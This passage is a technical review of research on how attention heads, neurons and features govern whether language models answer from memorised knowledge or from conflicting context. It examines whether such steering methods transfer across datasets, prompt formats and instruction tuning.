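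Answers that matched neither memory nor the context were also more common on relations other than capitals. After pruning towards memory, they averaged 3% of the output on World Capital, 16% on Official Language and 13% on Continent. In LLaMA2-13B, pruning cut context answers about continents from 93.3% to 45.4%, but memory answers rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%, and the remaining 43% matched neither. Guessing at random among about seven continents would give the memory answer roughly as often. The pruned heads therefore helped the model copy the false answer on this relation, but removing them did not restore the true one.

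The results in the other direction are less favourable to PH3 than the paper's summary suggests. The table below gives the mean percentages of context answers for the eight models, again calculated from the individual results where the paper reports no mean. "Document" is a version of World Capital in which a language model rewrote the false sentence as a longer text.

| Dataset | None | CAD | PH3 |
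|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 50.3 | 77.7 | 88.8 |
| World Capital, document | 39.6 | 59.8 | 69.2 |
| Official Language | 72.7 | 89.4 | 86.7 |
| Country | 62.5 | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| Continent | 71.5 | 86.1 | 79.5 |

PH3 beat context-aware decoding (CAD) by about ten points on capitals in both formats, but CAD did better on all three new relations. CAD doesn't search for components, so it has none that could fail to transfer. The largest gap, on continents, comes mostly from OPT-1.3B, where PH3 lowered the share of context answers from 80.8% to 44.1% and more than half of the output matched neither memory nor context. Based on these results, the only reason to prefer PH3 for making a model follow its context on new kinds of fact is that it takes less compute to run.

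The document version tests a change of format with the same facts. PH3 raised memory answers from 62% to 88% on average, leaving out OPT-2.7B, whose memory and context figures appear to be swapped in the published table. When used to favour context, PH3 raised context answers by about 30 points overall, but in Pythia-12B they fell from 35.4% to 33.3%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't merely rely on the positions of words in the prompt, which seems right. But these documents were not especially persuasive. Without steering, LLaMA2-7B gave the memory answer for 95.5% of them, compared with 46.3% after the single false sentence. The test is therefore milder than one with coherent passages like the Beijing paragraph, which models almost always follow.

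All these relations concern places, which is a narrow basis for calling heads universal. Yu and colleagues' most influential memory head promoted geographical words in general, and a head like that could pass all of Jin and colleagues' tests yet be useless for facts about people or companies. It would also help to know how well heads found on Country work on Country. If they did no better than the World Capital heads, the smaller gains on Country would reflect a harder dataset rather than poor transfer.

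### Athletes, authors and companies

Li and colleagues added relations that have little to do with countries, because earlier work had not tested transfer between unrelated kinds of fact. The table breaks down the average percentage of correct answers in their memory-direction experiments by relation.

| Relation | Gemma, no conflict: none | Gemma, no conflict: PH3 | Gemma, substitution: none | Gemma, substitution: PH3 | Gemma, substitution: JuICE |
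|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 94.1 | 84.3 | 15.1 | 64.3 | 95.1 |
| Official Language | 96.9 | 90.7 | 23.5 | 72.8 | 86.4 |
| Athlete Sport | 93.4 | 86.6 | 18.1 | 71.6 | 95.4 |
| Company Headquarter | 64.2 | 44.3 | 0.7 | 22.4 | 60.0 |
| Company Founder | 47.0 | 28.1 | 2.7 | 10.8 | 39.5 |
| Book Author | 73.0 | 33.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 75.5 |

In Gemma, PH3 restored most memory answers about languages and sports but few about companies. On books it did slightly worse than no steering. Li and colleagues conclude that PH3 transfers mainly to closely related datasets, citing languages as a success and company headquarters as a failure. But subject matter doesn't explain the pattern well, because PH3 did far better on which sport an athlete plays, which has nothing to do with geography, than on where a company has its headquarters.

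When the prompt contained no false statement, and so no conflict, pruning lowered Gemma's accuracy on books from 73.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy also fell by about 20 points on each of the two company relations, but by no more than ten on the three relations where steering worked. Some of the heads that PH3 removed may therefore help Gemma recall authors and founders, even though they work against memory in conflicts about capitals. This can't fully explain the result for books, because the pruned model still recalled a third of the authors without a conflict but only 4.8% with one.

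LLaMA2-7B shows a different pattern. After a substitution conflict, PH3 brought it close to or above its accuracy without a conflict on all six relations, including 92.0% on books and 74.0% on headquarters. The heads from World Capital do transfer to unrelated facts in this model, as long as the false statement stays short. Coherent passages change this:

| Relation | LLaMA2-7B, no conflict: none | Substitution: PH3 | Coherent: PH3 | Coherent: JuICE |
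|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 95.1 | 95.7 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| Official Language | 95.7 | 90.7 | 84.0 | 94.4 |
| Athlete Sport | 90.4 | 87.4 | 37.5 | 91.0 |
| Company Headquarter | 75.2 | 74.0 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| Company Founder | 57.5 | 52.2 | 32.6 | 54.1 |
| Book Author | 81.4 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 88.5 |

PH3 still worked on a new relation and on a longer passage about capitals. When both the relation and the format changed, its score fell by more than 60 points on headquarters and 50 on sports. The drop was even larger on LLaMA3-8B, where PH3 scored 87.4% on books after a single false sentence and 4.9% after a passage. Jin and colleagues varied the relation and the format one at a time, so their tests could not have revealed this problem. In a deployed model's inputs, both would regularly change at once.

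JuICE also selects its heads using capitals, with only four examples, but those heads work much better on other relations. In LLaMA2-7B, its accuracy on every relation was either within four points of the accuracy without a conflict or above it. In Gemma, the largest shortfall in the table is about ten points, on languages. This is the best evidence so far that one fixed list of heads can steer a model on many kinds of facts.

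But the list of heads isn't enough alone. When Li and colleagues used the same heads in a single run, without the outputs that JuICE saves from a first run, Gemma scored 2.9% on coherent passages about books. With both runs, it scored 68.0%. They also set the scaling factors on a validation set, so the experiment shows that the choice of heads transfers, but not that the complete setting, including the scaling factors, does.

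### CUB: from single sentences to real documents

*CUB* uses prompts that differ more from those on which researchers usually find attention heads. It covers 11 models, three datasets and seven methods, counting PH3's two directions separately, with PH3 run on six of the models. Each question comes with a correct passage, a passage with a conflicting answer, or an irrelevant passage.

The three datasets differ greatly in difficulty:

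- The CounterFact prompts contain one short statement, 46 characters long on average. Capitals make up 80% of the facts, so these prompts closely resemble the ones on which Jin and colleagues developed PH3.
- The prompts from Natural Questions (NQ) pair a question with part of a Wikipedia page, about 1,800 characters long on average. A language model supplied the false answers for the conflicting versions.
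- DRUID contains claims that fact-checkers have examined, with evidence from the web. The model must answer "True", "False" or "None", and "None" means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

The table shows the effect of using PH3 to make the models rely more on context, averaged over the six models. For correct and conflicting passages, the score is the percentage of prompts for which the model gives the answer that the passage supports. For irrelevant passages, it is the percentage for which the model keeps the answer it gave without any passage. Higher is better in all three cases.

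| Model | CounterFact, conflicting: none | PH3 | NQ, conflicting: none | PH3 | DRUID, conflicting: none | PH3 | CounterFact, irrelevant: none | PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 | 99.4 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 81.0 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5 | 89.7 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 91.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1 | 99.0 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 11.6 | 40.4 | 80.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 31.7 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 86.2 | 59.8 |
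| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 96.3 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 23.6 | 50.1 | 79.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.9 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 54.1 |
| Mean | 49.9 | 85.2 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 29.9 | 38.4 | 83.7 | 50.1 |

On conflicting CounterFact prompts, PH3 raised scores by 35 points on average. The researchers describe these scores as near perfect, which is true of three of the six models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 42.5%. On NQ, only Pythia-6.9B improved, by 2.4 points, and the average score fell slightly.

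The gains on DRUID came almost entirely from two Qwen base models, and may not mean that these models read the evidence better. In about 84% of DRUID's conflicting examples, the evidence is insufficient, so the target answer is "None". A model that simply said "None" more often would score higher on these examples and lower on prompts with conclusive evidence. Consistent with this, PH3 lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on prompts with correct evidence from 84.7% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91.8% to 83.4%.

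PH3 made models less likely to keep their own answer when the prompt contained irrelevant text, a problem that conflict tests miss. On CounterFact, the share of prompts on which they kept it fell from 84% to 50%. One prompt claims that a Japanese comic was created in Denmark, then asks where the White Stripes, a rock band from Detroit, originated. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Detroit" when it saw only the question. Without PH3, adding the irrelevant sentence changed the answer to "Michigan", which the score counts as an error although it is also true. With PH3, the next token was "C", possibly the start of "Copenhagen", so the pruned model seems to have used the text in the prompt regardless of its relevance.

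Pruning towards memory with PH3 shows the same divide between short statements and documents. It raised the average share of factually correct answers from 38% to 58% with conflicting CounterFact statements, but left it at 13% with conflicting NQ passages. The models knew fewer of the NQ answers, which left less room to improve, but they still answered between 21% and 47% of the questions correctly when given irrelevant passages.

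### Did the heads fail, or was there nothing to fix?

The prompts may also explain the contrast between CounterFact and NQ. The default prompts for NQ and DRUID contained instructions and two worked examples, while those for CounterFact had no examples and, for the base models, no instruction. When the researchers picked the best of about a dozen prompts for each model, all six models scored between 94% and 100% on conflicting CounterFact statements. Four of the six did better this way than with PH3. The researchers therefore ask whether some methods help only when the prompt is poor.

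If so, the heads might not be specific to short statements about capitals. Pruning them might have much the same effect as adding an instruction, which the NQ prompts already included. Running PH3 on NQ without that instruction would separate the two explanations. A large gain would mean that the heads transfer, but that pruning them duplicates what a good prompt does. Either way, a user working on NQ can write an instruction more easily than search for heads.

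### What tuning on every dataset leaves untested

*CUB* tuned PH3 separately for each model, dataset and direction on 198 validation examples. The tuning set how many of the top-ranked heads to consider and which type to prune: memory heads, context heads or both, with or without the heads that appear on both lists. The published sets seem to come from one ranking per model, cut off at different lengths, because most heads in the shorter lists also appear in the longer ones.

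This design tests whether a ranking is useful to someone with labelled examples of the new task, but not whether the set chosen on CounterFact would work on NQ without any NQ examples. Tuning on the target data should help PH3, so its failure to improve the NQ scores is stronger evidence against transfer than a success would have been for it.

Tuning may also have hidden larger effects, both helpful and harmful. The researchers chose the settings that performed best on average across correct, conflicting and irrelevant texts. A set of heads that helped a lot with conflicting texts but did equal harm with irrelevant ones would therefore have ranked below a set that did almost nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, the tuned set contains a single head.

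That head is labelled a context head, although the aim was to increase the use of context. Tuning also selected seven context heads to remove from Pythia-6.9B so that it would follow the evidence in DRUID. Six of those seven were also removed to make the model favour memory on CounterFact. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one set of six heads was used both to strengthen context on NQ and to strengthen memory on DRUID.

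The effects in these cases are too small to show that heads reverse their roles between tasks. Removing the six Qwen heads changed the score on conflicting NQ passages by 0.2 points, and removing the seven Pythia heads changed the score on DRUID by 0.7. When no option helps much, small random differences among the validation examples can decide which one scores best. The cases do show that the labels "memory head" and "context head" were a poor guide to which heads to prune on these two datasets.

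A direct test would be to take the set of components tuned on each of CounterFact, NQ and DRUID and run it unchanged on the other two. Comparing each result with that of the set tuned on the target dataset would show how much performance depends on having examples from the task.

### A search for heads shared by all conflicts

These experiments all take heads found on one task and test them on another. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked instead for heads that matter in most conflicts of a given kind. They studied contradictions within memory, where a model has learned two incompatible facts and the prompt contains neither.

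To create such contradictions, they wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For half of them, a second biography gave a different university or employer. The researchers further trained four models on these texts, then asked each model to complete sentences about where a person studied or worked. They also trained a twin of each model on the same people, leaving out the contradictory biographies. If selected heads carry the relevant information, copying their outputs from the twin into the conflicted model should make it give the twin's answer. Separate experiments used real facts, some of which never change, while others change over time or are disputed. For these, the researchers created contradictions by replacing the stated fact with an alternative.

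For each of 1,000 contradictions, Pham and colleagues listed the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. They then patched only the heads that recurred in at least half of the cases. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped with this shared set and with the 30 heads chosen separately for each prompt.

| Model | Shared heads | Fictional people: shared | Fictional people: chosen per prompt | Real facts: shared | Real facts: chosen per prompt |
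|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 | 4.7 | 68.1 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27 | 46.9 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 52.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 | 33.1 | 97.8 | 16.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 14.2 | 35.4 |

The shared heads flipped far fewer answers than heads chosen for each prompt. Part of the gap comes from patching fewer heads, especially in GPT-2 XL, where the shared set had only five of 1,200 heads and was unlikely to have much effect. The comparison is fairer in Llama-3.2-1B, where the two sets are nearly the same size. Heads chosen for each prompt flipped 80.5% of that model's answers about fictional people, and the shared heads flipped 46.9%. Some heads in that model seem to work across facts, but much of the effect depends on heads that vary from fact to fact.

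Pham and colleagues conclude that models probably have no dedicated circuit for conflicts, and that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts. They note that their selection rule was coarse and that they left out the feed-forward layers, and they present the result only as evidence against a "readily discoverable" shared circuit.

The experiment can't settle whether the heads Jin and colleagues found are universal, because its prompts contain no false statement for a context head to copy. It does suggest that a list of memory heads found on one set of facts will miss some of the heads that matter for another.

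Pham and colleagues also patched whole attention layers, which provides a small test of transfer. In Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B, the same layer had the largest effect on answers about both fictional people and real facts. In Qwen3-4B, the best layer for fictional people flipped 14.6% of the answers about real facts, compared with 27.4% for the best layer for real facts. The important layers were near the end of the network in all four models, so the approximate location carries over between datasets better than the exact component does.

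### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

There is less evidence about the components that IRCAN and SpARE select, and *CUB* includes neither method. Shi and colleagues chose IRCAN's neurons separately for every dataset, and their check on reworded prompts kept the same questions, so neither result shows whether the neurons work on another task. A simple test would be to strengthen the neurons found on MemoTrap and measure the same model's accuracy on COSE_KRE, then do the reverse. Neurons that only promote a word from the prompt should help on MemoTrap but not on COSE_KRE.

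The FaithEval experiment by Zhang and colleagues does test whether SpARE's features transfer, and SpARE did badly on it in both Llama models. The test was harder than PH3's, because SpARE had to reuse exactly the same features, while PH3's set of heads could be adjusted for each dataset in CUB. The result is therefore only weak evidence that features transfer less well than heads. A fair comparison would choose heads, neurons and features on the same prompts in one model, freeze all three sets, and measure them on the same new task.

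## Does further training change which components matter?

Most searches for memory heads and context heads used base models, but the assistants people use have had further training, usually including instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses. A list of heads found in a base model is useful for such an assistant only if the same heads still matter after tuning.

Several findings give reason to expect some change. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which instruction tuning changed attention heads and the representations in feed-forward layers. The training examples may also shift the balance between memory and context. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text the user supplies. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding that models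 rely more on memory after training on many questions they could already answer.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere and colleagues consider two possible explanations for such a shift. They say tuning "rewires" a model if a largely new set of heads becomes critical, and "gates" it if the same heads stay critical but their influence changes.

### How instruction tuning changed the answers

The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on facts from ParaConflict. They kept only facts whose two answers are each a single token, which left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Well over half of the prompts are about which sport an athlete plays; one false statement is that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

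The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model followed the false statement.

| Model | Substitution: base | Substitution: tuned | Coherent: base | Coherent: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to repeat a false claim made in one sentence, but most of this effect disappeared with a longer passage. Tuning may not always shift models in this direction, since Fouilhé and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3 models. Pandere and colleagues also left out the chat template, the markers that normally frame a user's message, so the tuned models didn't receive input in its usual form.

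For the question about heads, the size of the shift on substitution prompts matters more than its direction, because something inside these models must have changed to produce the shift.

### Comparing the heads

Researchers often describe a model as a network whose nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge connects one node's output to a later node's input. A circuit is the part of this network that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task.

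To rank the heads, Pandere and colleagues used a gradient score. It estimates how much a small change in a head's output would alter the gap between the logits of the context answer and the memory answer. They then compared the top ten heads of the base model, $A$, with the top ten of the tuned model, $B$, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten that share eight heads contain 12 distinct heads in total, so $J = 8/12 = 0.67$. With nine shared heads, $J = 0.82$. The researchers had decided in advance that values above 0.6 would count as gating and values below 0.3 as rewiring.

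On substitution prompts, the two versions shared eight of their top ten heads in Llama and nine each in Qwen and Gemma. On coherent prompts, they shared eight in Llama, ten in Qwen and eight in Gemma. Lists picked at random would rarely share more than one head. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median position shifted by at most two layers.

Qwen's result is closer to the threshold than these counts suggest. With context heads and memory heads listed separately, the two versions shared eight of their top ten context heads and seven of their top ten memory heads. The average Jaccard index was 0.60, right at the threshold.

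It would help to know how much the lists vary without any tuning. If two random halves of the prompts gave lists for the same base model that shared only eight heads, sharing eight after tuning would not be evidence of change. The gradient score is also only an approximation. The researchers checked it with path patching, and the two rankings correlated positively in all six models, although no individual correlation was statistically significant. They checked only the 20 heads that the gradient score had picked, so they couldn't find heads that the score had missed.

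They also gave each head a superposition index, which describes how it divides its influence between memory and context:

$$S = \frac{p_c - p_m}{|p_c| + |p_m|}$$

Here $p_c$ and $p_m$ are the head's direct effects on the logits of the context answer and the memory answer. A head that adds 3 to "basketball" and 1 to "football" gets $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. The index runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head. After tuning, only two or three heads per family switched between favouring memory and favouring context, and the average index moved by less than 0.05.

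Like a difference of logits, the index can't distinguish a head that retrieves "football" from one that suppresses "basketball". It also can't detect gating, because it is a ratio. If tuning halves both of a head's effects, to 1.5 and 0.5, the index is still 0.5. A stable index therefore shows that heads kept their balance between the two answers, but not whether tuning changed their strength.

### Comparing the connections

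Two models could use the same heads but pass information between them differently, so Pandere and colleagues also compared the edges, which are the connections between nodes. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can test an edge by replacing one earlier node's contribution to a later node's input without changing the others. But the models in this study have between 87,000 and 390,000 edges, and testing each edge would take a separate run.

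Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed that it needs only two forward runs of the model and one backward pass. For the edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{T}\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on an altered one. In this study, the altered prompt has "soccer" in place of "basketball". The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how the quantity of interest, such as the gap between the two answers, responds to a small change in the input of $v$. If the output of $u$ changes by −2 in a direction where each unit raises the gap by 0.3, the score is −0.6.

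Like other gradient scores, EAP can misjudge large changes. On one task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and the effects of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averaged the gradient over several points between the two prompts, much as IRCAN does for a single neuron. Pandere and colleagues used this version with five points.

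Of the 50 strongest edges in each version, the base and tuned models shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen, which gives Jaccard indices of 0.61, 0.54 and 0.39. By the thresholds set in advance, Llama kept its edges, while Gemma and Qwen fell in the undecided range. The researchers conclude that edges tend to change more than heads do. That conclusion depends on how many edges are compared, because the index is 0.67 in all three families for the ten strongest edges. The researchers could compare edges only on substitution prompts, because their method of lining up the two prompts fails when a passage repeats the false answer.

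An earlier study found a larger difference between heads and connections. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4b on mathematical tasks that it initially did badly. On three of those tasks, the circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its nodes. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a circuit, in which a node stays as long as at least one of its edges does. The tasks also differ from knowledge conflicts because a model learning arithmetic has to acquire an ability, while a base model can already both recall "football" and copy "basketball".

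Even a precise overlap figure wouldn't show that one circuit can perform another's task. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. Run on the capitals task, the category circuit recovered about 61% of the performance of the task's own circuit, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Most of the overlaps between base and tuned models are in a similar middle range, where which components differ may matter as much as how many match.

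### Silencing the heads in both versions

An intervention gives better evidence than overlap. Pandere and colleagues replaced the output of each of the top five context heads with its average and counted context answers again. The table shows how far the rate of context answers fell on substitution prompts, with relative falls calculated from the rates in the earlier table.

| Model | Base: points | Base: relative fall | Tuned: points | Tuned: relative fall |
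|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31 | 46% | 10 | 38% |
| Qwen | 41 | 64% | 12 | 55% |
| Gemma | 83 | 95% | 34 | 92% |

Silencing the top five memory heads raised the rate of context answers by 4 to 25 points, while silencing five random heads from the upper layers changed it by at most three points on average. The effect looks much weaker in the tuned models, but they gave fewer context answers before any heads were silenced. In relative terms, silencing the five memory heads did almost as much in the tuned version as in the base version.

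These results favour gating. When the same method is used before and after tuning, its lists of top-ranked heads largely overlap, and those heads have similar causal importance. The data from all three families are inconsistent with rewiring in the researchers' sense of a mostly new set of heads.

But the change in strength is still an inference. The ranking covers only attention heads, so tuning could have altered the feed-forward layers and left the heads mostly unchanged. One could test this by copying the outputs of the shared heads from the base model into the tuned one. If the tuned model then followed the false sentence as often as the base model does, those heads would explain the shift. The study also covers only models of three to four billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the findings hold for larger ones.

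### Following circuits while a model trains

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. It examines "locate-then-update", a practice in which developers find the components a task depends on, freeze everything else and train only those components. The practice assumes that the components that matter before training will still be the right ones to change as training proceeds.

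They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on one task at a time, usually alongside a second task whose performance they wanted to preserve, and repeated the circuit search throughout training. Their components are single weight matrices inside the attention and feed-forward layers. To measure movement, they added up the change in every edge's effect $I$:

$$D = \sum_{i \to j} \big|\,I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{before}}(i \to j)\,\big|$$

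Attention components usually moved further than feed-forward ones. In Mistral-7B, the distances were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for feed-forward on a copying task, and 1.20 and 0.41 on a set of factual completions (in units of $10^{-5}$). There were exceptions, such as a pronoun task in which feed-forward components moved slightly further. Circuits moved even after training on examples that the model already answered perfectly.

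The researchers then trained only 800 components of Mistral-7B, chosen either by a circuit search beforehand or at random. On arithmetic, both versions did better than training the whole model, but the circuit search had no substantial advantage over the random choice. They ran a similar comparison on unlearning, which trains a model to lose an ability. The score for forgetting with located components was 0.955 on the copying task and 0.736 on biological knowledge, compared with 0.952 and 0.716 with random ones. Chen and colleagues argue that localization looks successful in published work because that work mostly concerns facts, whose feed-forward components move less, but the 0.02 difference on biological knowledge is weak evidence for this explanation.

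A different experiment supports their main claim more directly. They fine-tuned a copy of the model, located the important components there, and then used the resulting list to guide training of the original. On arithmetic, this worked considerably better than using a list made before training. The method is hardly practical because it requires training twice, but the result suggests that the usual list fails partly because the important components change during training.

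The contradiction with *Rewired or Gated?* may arise largely because the studies measure change differently. Suppose training halves the effects of two edges, from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1. The circuit distance is 3, which counts as movement, but the edges keep their order, so a comparison of top-ranked edges would show perfect overlap. Chen and colleagues write that training replaced many critical components, but the figures they give for this are distances, and gating would produce large distances too.

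None of the 15 tasks in their study is a knowledge conflict, in which memory and context favour different answers. The factual completions resemble the memory side of a conflict, but their prompts, such as "Angela Merkel's second husband is professor Joachim", contain no false statement. The copying task resembles the context side, since the model sees "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and has to finish the name. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may also change a circuit differently from broad instruction tuning.

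Their criticism applies when someone trains a model further and keeps using the list of heads found beforehand. It doesn't apply to PH3 as Jin and colleagues used it, because they searched each model and then steered that same model without changing its weights.

### Same heads, same connections, same intervention

An intervention can stop working after further training even if the same heads and connections remain important. In an invented example, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 3 in a base model, and one context head contributes 4 to that lead. Pruning the head puts "Paris" ahead by 1. After tuning, the lead is still 3, but the head contributes only 2 and a feed-forward layer contributes the other 1. The head may still rank first and have the same connections, but pruning it now leaves "Rome" ahead by 1.

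The evidence that components survive further training is strongest for heads, at least in the three model families that Pandere and colleagues compared. The evidence for connections is mixed, with Llama on one side of the threshold and Qwen and Gemma in between. The researchers expect intervention methods such as PH3 to transfer from base models to their tuned versions, but they don't report applying the heads and settings found on a base model unchanged to its tuned version.

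Other studies suggest that further training can change how well an intervention works. In *CUB*, PH3 helped the base Qwen2.5-1.5B far more than its Instruct version on short conflicting statements, even though the researchers tuned the set of heads separately for each model. Minder and colleagues did reuse one intervention, a direction in the residual stream, across related models, and it failed mainly in the fine-tuned base model. Their result concerns a direction rather than a set of heads, but it suggests that an intervention can still work after one kind of further training and largely fail after another.

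### What training data determine in small models

The studies of full-size models start from networks that others trained on data the researchers couldn't control. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) instead trained models from scratch and wrote a program to generate every training document. Their models have 26 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of those in *Rewired or Gated?*.

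The two conflicting values are both in the context, and memory plays no part because each document assigns new values. For example, a document might contain three statements that Anna's city is Rome, later one that it is Oslo, and then a question about her current city. A model can find "Oslo" by taking either the latest value or the rarest one, and the two rules give the same answer on every training document. Liao and Liang varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question, which gave 25 settings. They trained three models for each setting with different random seeds, and each of the 75 models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

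To separate the rules, the researchers changed every "Rome" except the first to "Oslo". "Oslo" is still the latest value and the correct answer, but "Rome" is now the rarest. If the edit makes "Rome" more likely relative to "Oslo", the model's answer depends at least partly on rarity. They measured the share of documents where this happened.

In 13 of the 25 settings, that share differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme case, it was 10% with one seed, 48% with another and 98% with the third. Someone who trained only the first model and someone who trained only the third would have confidently drawn opposite conclusions. Averaged over seeds and distances, the share still rose with repetition, from 48% at three repetitions to 96% at twelve, before falling to 88% at sixteen. Liao and Liang attribute the variation to both rules giving the same training loss,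 so the data don't favour either one.

The timing was much more consistent. Early in training, some models copied whatever was at a fixed distance from the end of the document. They later switched abruptly to looking up the right item, and this switch happened earlier with more repetition. It came after an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps with three repetitions, depending on the seed, compared with 740 to 1,180 steps with eight.

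The rule could also change late in training. In one run, the share of documents showing dependence on rarity rose from 34% at step 10,000 to 86% at step 12,000. Accuracy was 100% at both points, and the change was not visible in the training loss. So further training, even on the same kind of data, can change how a model resolves a conflict without affecting its test score.

Liao and Liang edited documents rather than components, so their results don't show whether different heads became important. But they do show why studying one trained model may not be enough. *Rewired or Gated?* uses only one tuned model per family, and repeating the tuning with a different seed might change how much the tuned model's heads overlap with the base model's.

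## Can one fixed setting serve tasks that need different sources?

Even if a search found heads that kept the same role across all kinds of prompt, all datasets and any amount of further training, someone would still have to decide whether to strengthen memory or context. The right choice can differ between two prompts that contain the same false sentence. If a user supplies "The capital of France is Rome", the right answer is "Rome" when they ask for the capital according to this document, but "Paris" when they ask for the capital according to what the model knows. An intervention that always favoured context would produce "Rome" both times, so the second answer would be wrong even if the intervention worked perfectly.

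### One false sentence under two instructions

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compared two prompts on 100 questions from PopQA, a dataset largely about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

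Under the first instruction, all five models had a published rate of 100% for following the false sentence. The table shows the results under the second instruction. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Published rate of following the false sentence | Memory answers in 100 | Answers matching neither in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 61 | 34 |
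| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 26 | 11 |

The published rates appear to leave out answers that matched neither source. Gemini's 11.8% fits 6 answers out of 51, so about half of its answers are missing. Some of the missing answers may be memory answers that the scoring didn't recognise, because it ignored words shorter than six letters. The instruction clearly stopped Gemini from copying the false sentence, but it is less clear how often Gemini then gave the answer it had learned.

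The second prompt also changed two things at once, since it named the source to use and cast doubt on the document. Even so, the results suggest that strengthening context would gain almost nothing under the first instruction and could do harm under the second. Strengthening memory could help most in Llama and DeepSeek, which often followed the false sentence against instructions. These are also the two models with open weights, which provide the access to internals that the component methods need.

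### Keeping the facts and changing the task

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) varied the task more widely. (This Sun is not the lead author of *ReDeEP*.) It started from two datasets in which each question has at least two defensible answers, each with a supporting passage. For example, one question is what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. One passage supports fishing, and another supports fields such as IT, medicine and trading.

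They asked each model several times, in different words, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. The accepted answer became the memory answer and the rejected one the context answer. GPT-4o also wrote two more passages for each question, one that adds an explanation to the contradicting passage and one that supports an implausible answer.

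The same questions then appeared in five tasks:

- In extraction, the model copies the sentence that answers the question.
- In the context-only task, it answers from the passage and ignores its own beliefs.
- In the memory-only task, it ignores the passage.
- In the combined task, it uses both its own knowledge and the passage, and should give both answers.
- In the retrieval task, it sees two passages that disagree and should again give both answers.

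All the tasks except extraction were multiple choice with four options. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models. The table shows the open models' percentage of exactly correct answers on the two tasks that name a single source.

| Model | Context-only: passage agrees | Contradicts | Contradicts and explains | Memory-only: passage agrees | Contradicts | Contradicts and explains |
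|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

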